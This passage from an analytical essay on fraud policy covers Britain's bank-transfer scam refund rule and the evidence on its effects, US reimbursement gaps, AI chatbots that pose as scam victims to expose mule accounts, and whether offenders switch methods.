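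In one trial, UK Finance shared information about scams with a large platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. How much this hinders scammers depends on how many the platform was catching before, which UK Finance does not give. If it had been catching 50 in every 100, it would now catch 65. With 35 getting through instead of 50, a scammer would have to place 43% more advertisements to reach the same audience. If it had been catching 10, it would now catch 13, and the scammer would have to place only 3% more.

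UK Finance also wants a law requiring online marketplaces to verify sellers. It bases its case on where scams begin rather than on a measured fall in losses. Banks would benefit if platforms did more to prevent scams, but platforms can also stop a scam before the victim opens a banking app.

### Making banks pay

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who did not take enough care. The rule covers transfers within Britain by individuals, charities and very small businesses.

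A refund doesn't take money from the scammer, so the rule can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to stop payments before they go through. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that banks responded to the rule by improving their monitoring, holding back risky payments and having specialist staff talk to customers who seemed to be under a scammer's influence. They also looked harder for mule accounts, because a bank that received stolen money now had to pay half the refund. One firm said that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its controls, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

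Holding a payment gives the victim time to reconsider or ask someone for advice. This should help most in slow frauds. The average British romance scam in 2025 involved nearly ten payments, according to UK Finance, so a bank had several chances to intervene. But banks introduced holds along with other controls, so the effect of holds alone is hard to measure.

American law gives banks less reason to act. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, protects customers from unauthorised transfers, which do not include transfers they start themselves (Atlanta Fed, *Battle over consumer liability for eP2P*, 2022). Rust (2026) told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that any relief for scam victims comes from companies' voluntary policies. The payment network Zelle (2026), for example, requires its banks to refund "certain qualifying imposter scams". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee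 on Investigations' *PSI Majority Staff Report on Zelle* (2024) found that this policy covered only a small percentage of scam claims.

The difference in refunds is large. The three biggest banks that own Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023, according to Senate findings cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). In Britain, Frontier found that banks refunded 54% of losses before the rule and 65% after it, counting scams the rule does not cover. For scams it does cover, banks refunded 88% of the money lost, or £316 million in 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026).

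The effect on losses is harder to see.

| Year | British bank-transfer scams (UK Finance) | All American fraud reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £459.7 million | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | £484.0 million | over $12 billion |
| 2025 | £576.4 million | $15.9 billion |

British losses rose by 25% over the two years and American losses by more than half. The comparison is not a fair test of the rule, because the American total covers many more kinds of fraud and payment.

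Frontier estimated that scams over Britain's main instant-payment system took 21% less money in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. That is a more favourable result than the British column suggests. The results differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. If someone paid into a fake fund in early 2024 and her bank closed the claim in 2025, UK Finance would count the scam in 2025, although she paid before the rule began.

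Investment scams account for £114 million of the £117 million rise in UK Finance's total since 2023. They can take a year and a half to be discovered, so Frontier could not yet assess them. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about the frauds that most resemble romance-baiting. The rule also does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which such frauds often use.

Frontier had no comparison group either, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence is that the five firms with the most incoming fraud, relative to the payments they received, cut their fraud rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the least cut theirs by 23% at most. This is what one would expect if the rule worked, because firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from it. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some of these had weak controls and were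 catching up. Still, the banks' own accounts of why they invested make it likely that the rule caused at least part of the fall.

Critics of such rules worry that customers will become careless once someone else bears the loss. Frontier found no evidence of this, though only 24% of people surveyed in January 2025 knew the rule existed. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The rule cost payment firms between £44 million and £56 million a year in prevention and administration, less than the estimated fall in fraud. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the regulator planned to open a formal consultation on changes in December 2026. The PSR also promised to publish data at the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use.

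### Chatbots that pose as victims

AI also makes some defences less work. Scam-baiters have long pretended to be victims to waste scammers' time or learn where they collect their money, but each conversation took hours. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system in which a ChatGPT model wrote the messages. Over five months, the system emailed 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, posing as ten invented people.

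Scammers answered 1,285 of the emails, or 48.7%. About half of the addresses that didn't answer were already dead. In 466 conversations, the scammer revealed a bank account or other means of payment. That is 17.7% of all attempts and about a third of those that got an answer. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. The company running the system passed the details to banks and the authorities.

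A person reviewed every message before it went out, so the system was not fully automatic. For the first four months, the reviewers sent the model's messages unchanged. In the last month they could edit the messages, but they still sent 69% unchanged. Editing hardly changed the share of attempts that produced an account, but it may have helped the system get the details sooner, in an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9.

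The results measure only disclosures, so they don't show how many accounts the banks closed or how much money that saved. Closing an account within hours might cost a gang a lot of money, but an account the gang has already emptied is worth little.

### When the scammer is also a machine

Satyam and colleagues proposed in 2026 that such systems should plan strategically, because scammers will learn to look for them. In their model, a scammer never knows whether he is talking to a victim or a baiter. After each reply he updates his estimate by Bayes' rule:

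new chance of a victim = (v × b) / (v × b + a × (1 − b))

Here *b* is the scammer's earlier estimate that the person is a victim, *v* is the chance that a victim would send such a reply, and *a* is the chance that a baiter would. Suppose the scammer starts at 70% and gets a reply that 60% of victims and 30% of baiters would send. His estimate rises to 82%, and he is more likely to continue. A baiter therefore has to seem genuine until the scammer asks for money.

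They simulated thousands of these conversations, using payoffs in points that they chose themselves. The average scammer began to lose points when baiters made up between 55% and 60% of the people he talked to. That share would be hard to reach because it requires more than one baiter for every real person who answers a scammer. Baiters uncovered the most accounts at a lower share, about 45%, because scammers who meet many baiters give up on conversations sooner. These thresholds depend on the chosen payoffs, so they help explain how the contest works but don't predict the shares needed in practice.

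The simulation also shows what happens when talking becomes cheaper for the scammer, as it does when a model does it for him.

| Scammer's cost per turn | Conversations he abandons | Average turns | Baiters who obtain an account | His average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.0% | 9.9 | 21.8% | 29.3 |
| Half | 6.1% | 11.4 | 24.6% | 31.3 |
| A quarter | 0% | 12.8 | 36.8% | 33.7 |
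| An eighth | 0% | 13.4 | 32.1% | 40.1 |

Wasting his time hurts him less, so his average gain per conversation rises. But he also no longer abandons doubtful conversations, so he reveals more accounts. In the simulation he has 50 accounts and cannot replace them. They last for 758 conversations at full cost and 543 at an eighth of the cost, so he earns about 22,000 points in total either way.

An example with invented figures shows why accounts matter more than time. Suppose a pointless conversation costs a gang $3 with a human scammer and 5 cents with a model. One conversation in five exposes a mule account that costs $500 to replace, which averages $100 per conversation. Automation then cuts the gang's loss per conversation from $103 to $100.05. The defence remains nearly as effective, as long as banks close the accounts and mules stay expensive. It would be weaker against a gang that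 takes cryptocurrency, because a new wallet costs almost nothing.

A scammer with a model can also contact more people. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same number of baiters across eight times as many contacts, the scammer's 50 accounts lasted nearly four times as long, and he earned about seven times as much in total. Defenders would have to run more baiters as scammers contact more people, which they can afford only if a person no longer has to review every message.

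### Whether offenders switch

Each of these measures could displace abuse instead of preventing it. A banned propagandist can use an open-weight model, and a scammer whose advertisements fail can try phone calls. When Myanmar's army raided scam compounds near the Thai border, new ones appeared deeper inside the country. Offenders also switch between fraud and other crimes, and some of the people British police recently charged with fraud had previously been involved in serious violent crime.

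Some of this can be measured for the British refund rule. Scam payments sent abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Even if the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, that would offset only a little over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose more, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023. Frontier's estimate of the fall already includes many of them, so they should not be subtracted again. The consumer group Which? also points to transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover either. Scam payments of this kind nearly quadrupled in number in 2025 but totalled only £9.2 million.

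Scammers may also have changed the stories they tell victims. Between 2021 and 2025, British losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by £82 million, while losses to investment scams rose by £50 million. UK Finance credits public warnings for the fall. The totals don't show whether the same gangs moved from one fraud to the other.

Displacement is only partial, because switching methods leaves offenders worse off and some stop instead, as most of the West German motorcycle thieves did. An offender presumably chose his first method because it paid best. Suppose it earns him £100 a day, while his next-best fraud would earn £60 and an honest job £80. If a bank blocks the first method, he takes the job. If an honest job would pay him only £40, he would switch to the other fraud, but he would still take less from his victims.

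AI weakens this reply because it makes switching cheaper. A gang shut out by British banks once had to hire new staff to work in Polish or Portuguese, but now it can use AI translation for almost nothing. Its departure would appear as a success in British statistics. Measures are harder to avoid when they affect something many frauds share. For example, a fake landlord and a fake banker may use the same mule account, and both have to find another when a bank closes it.
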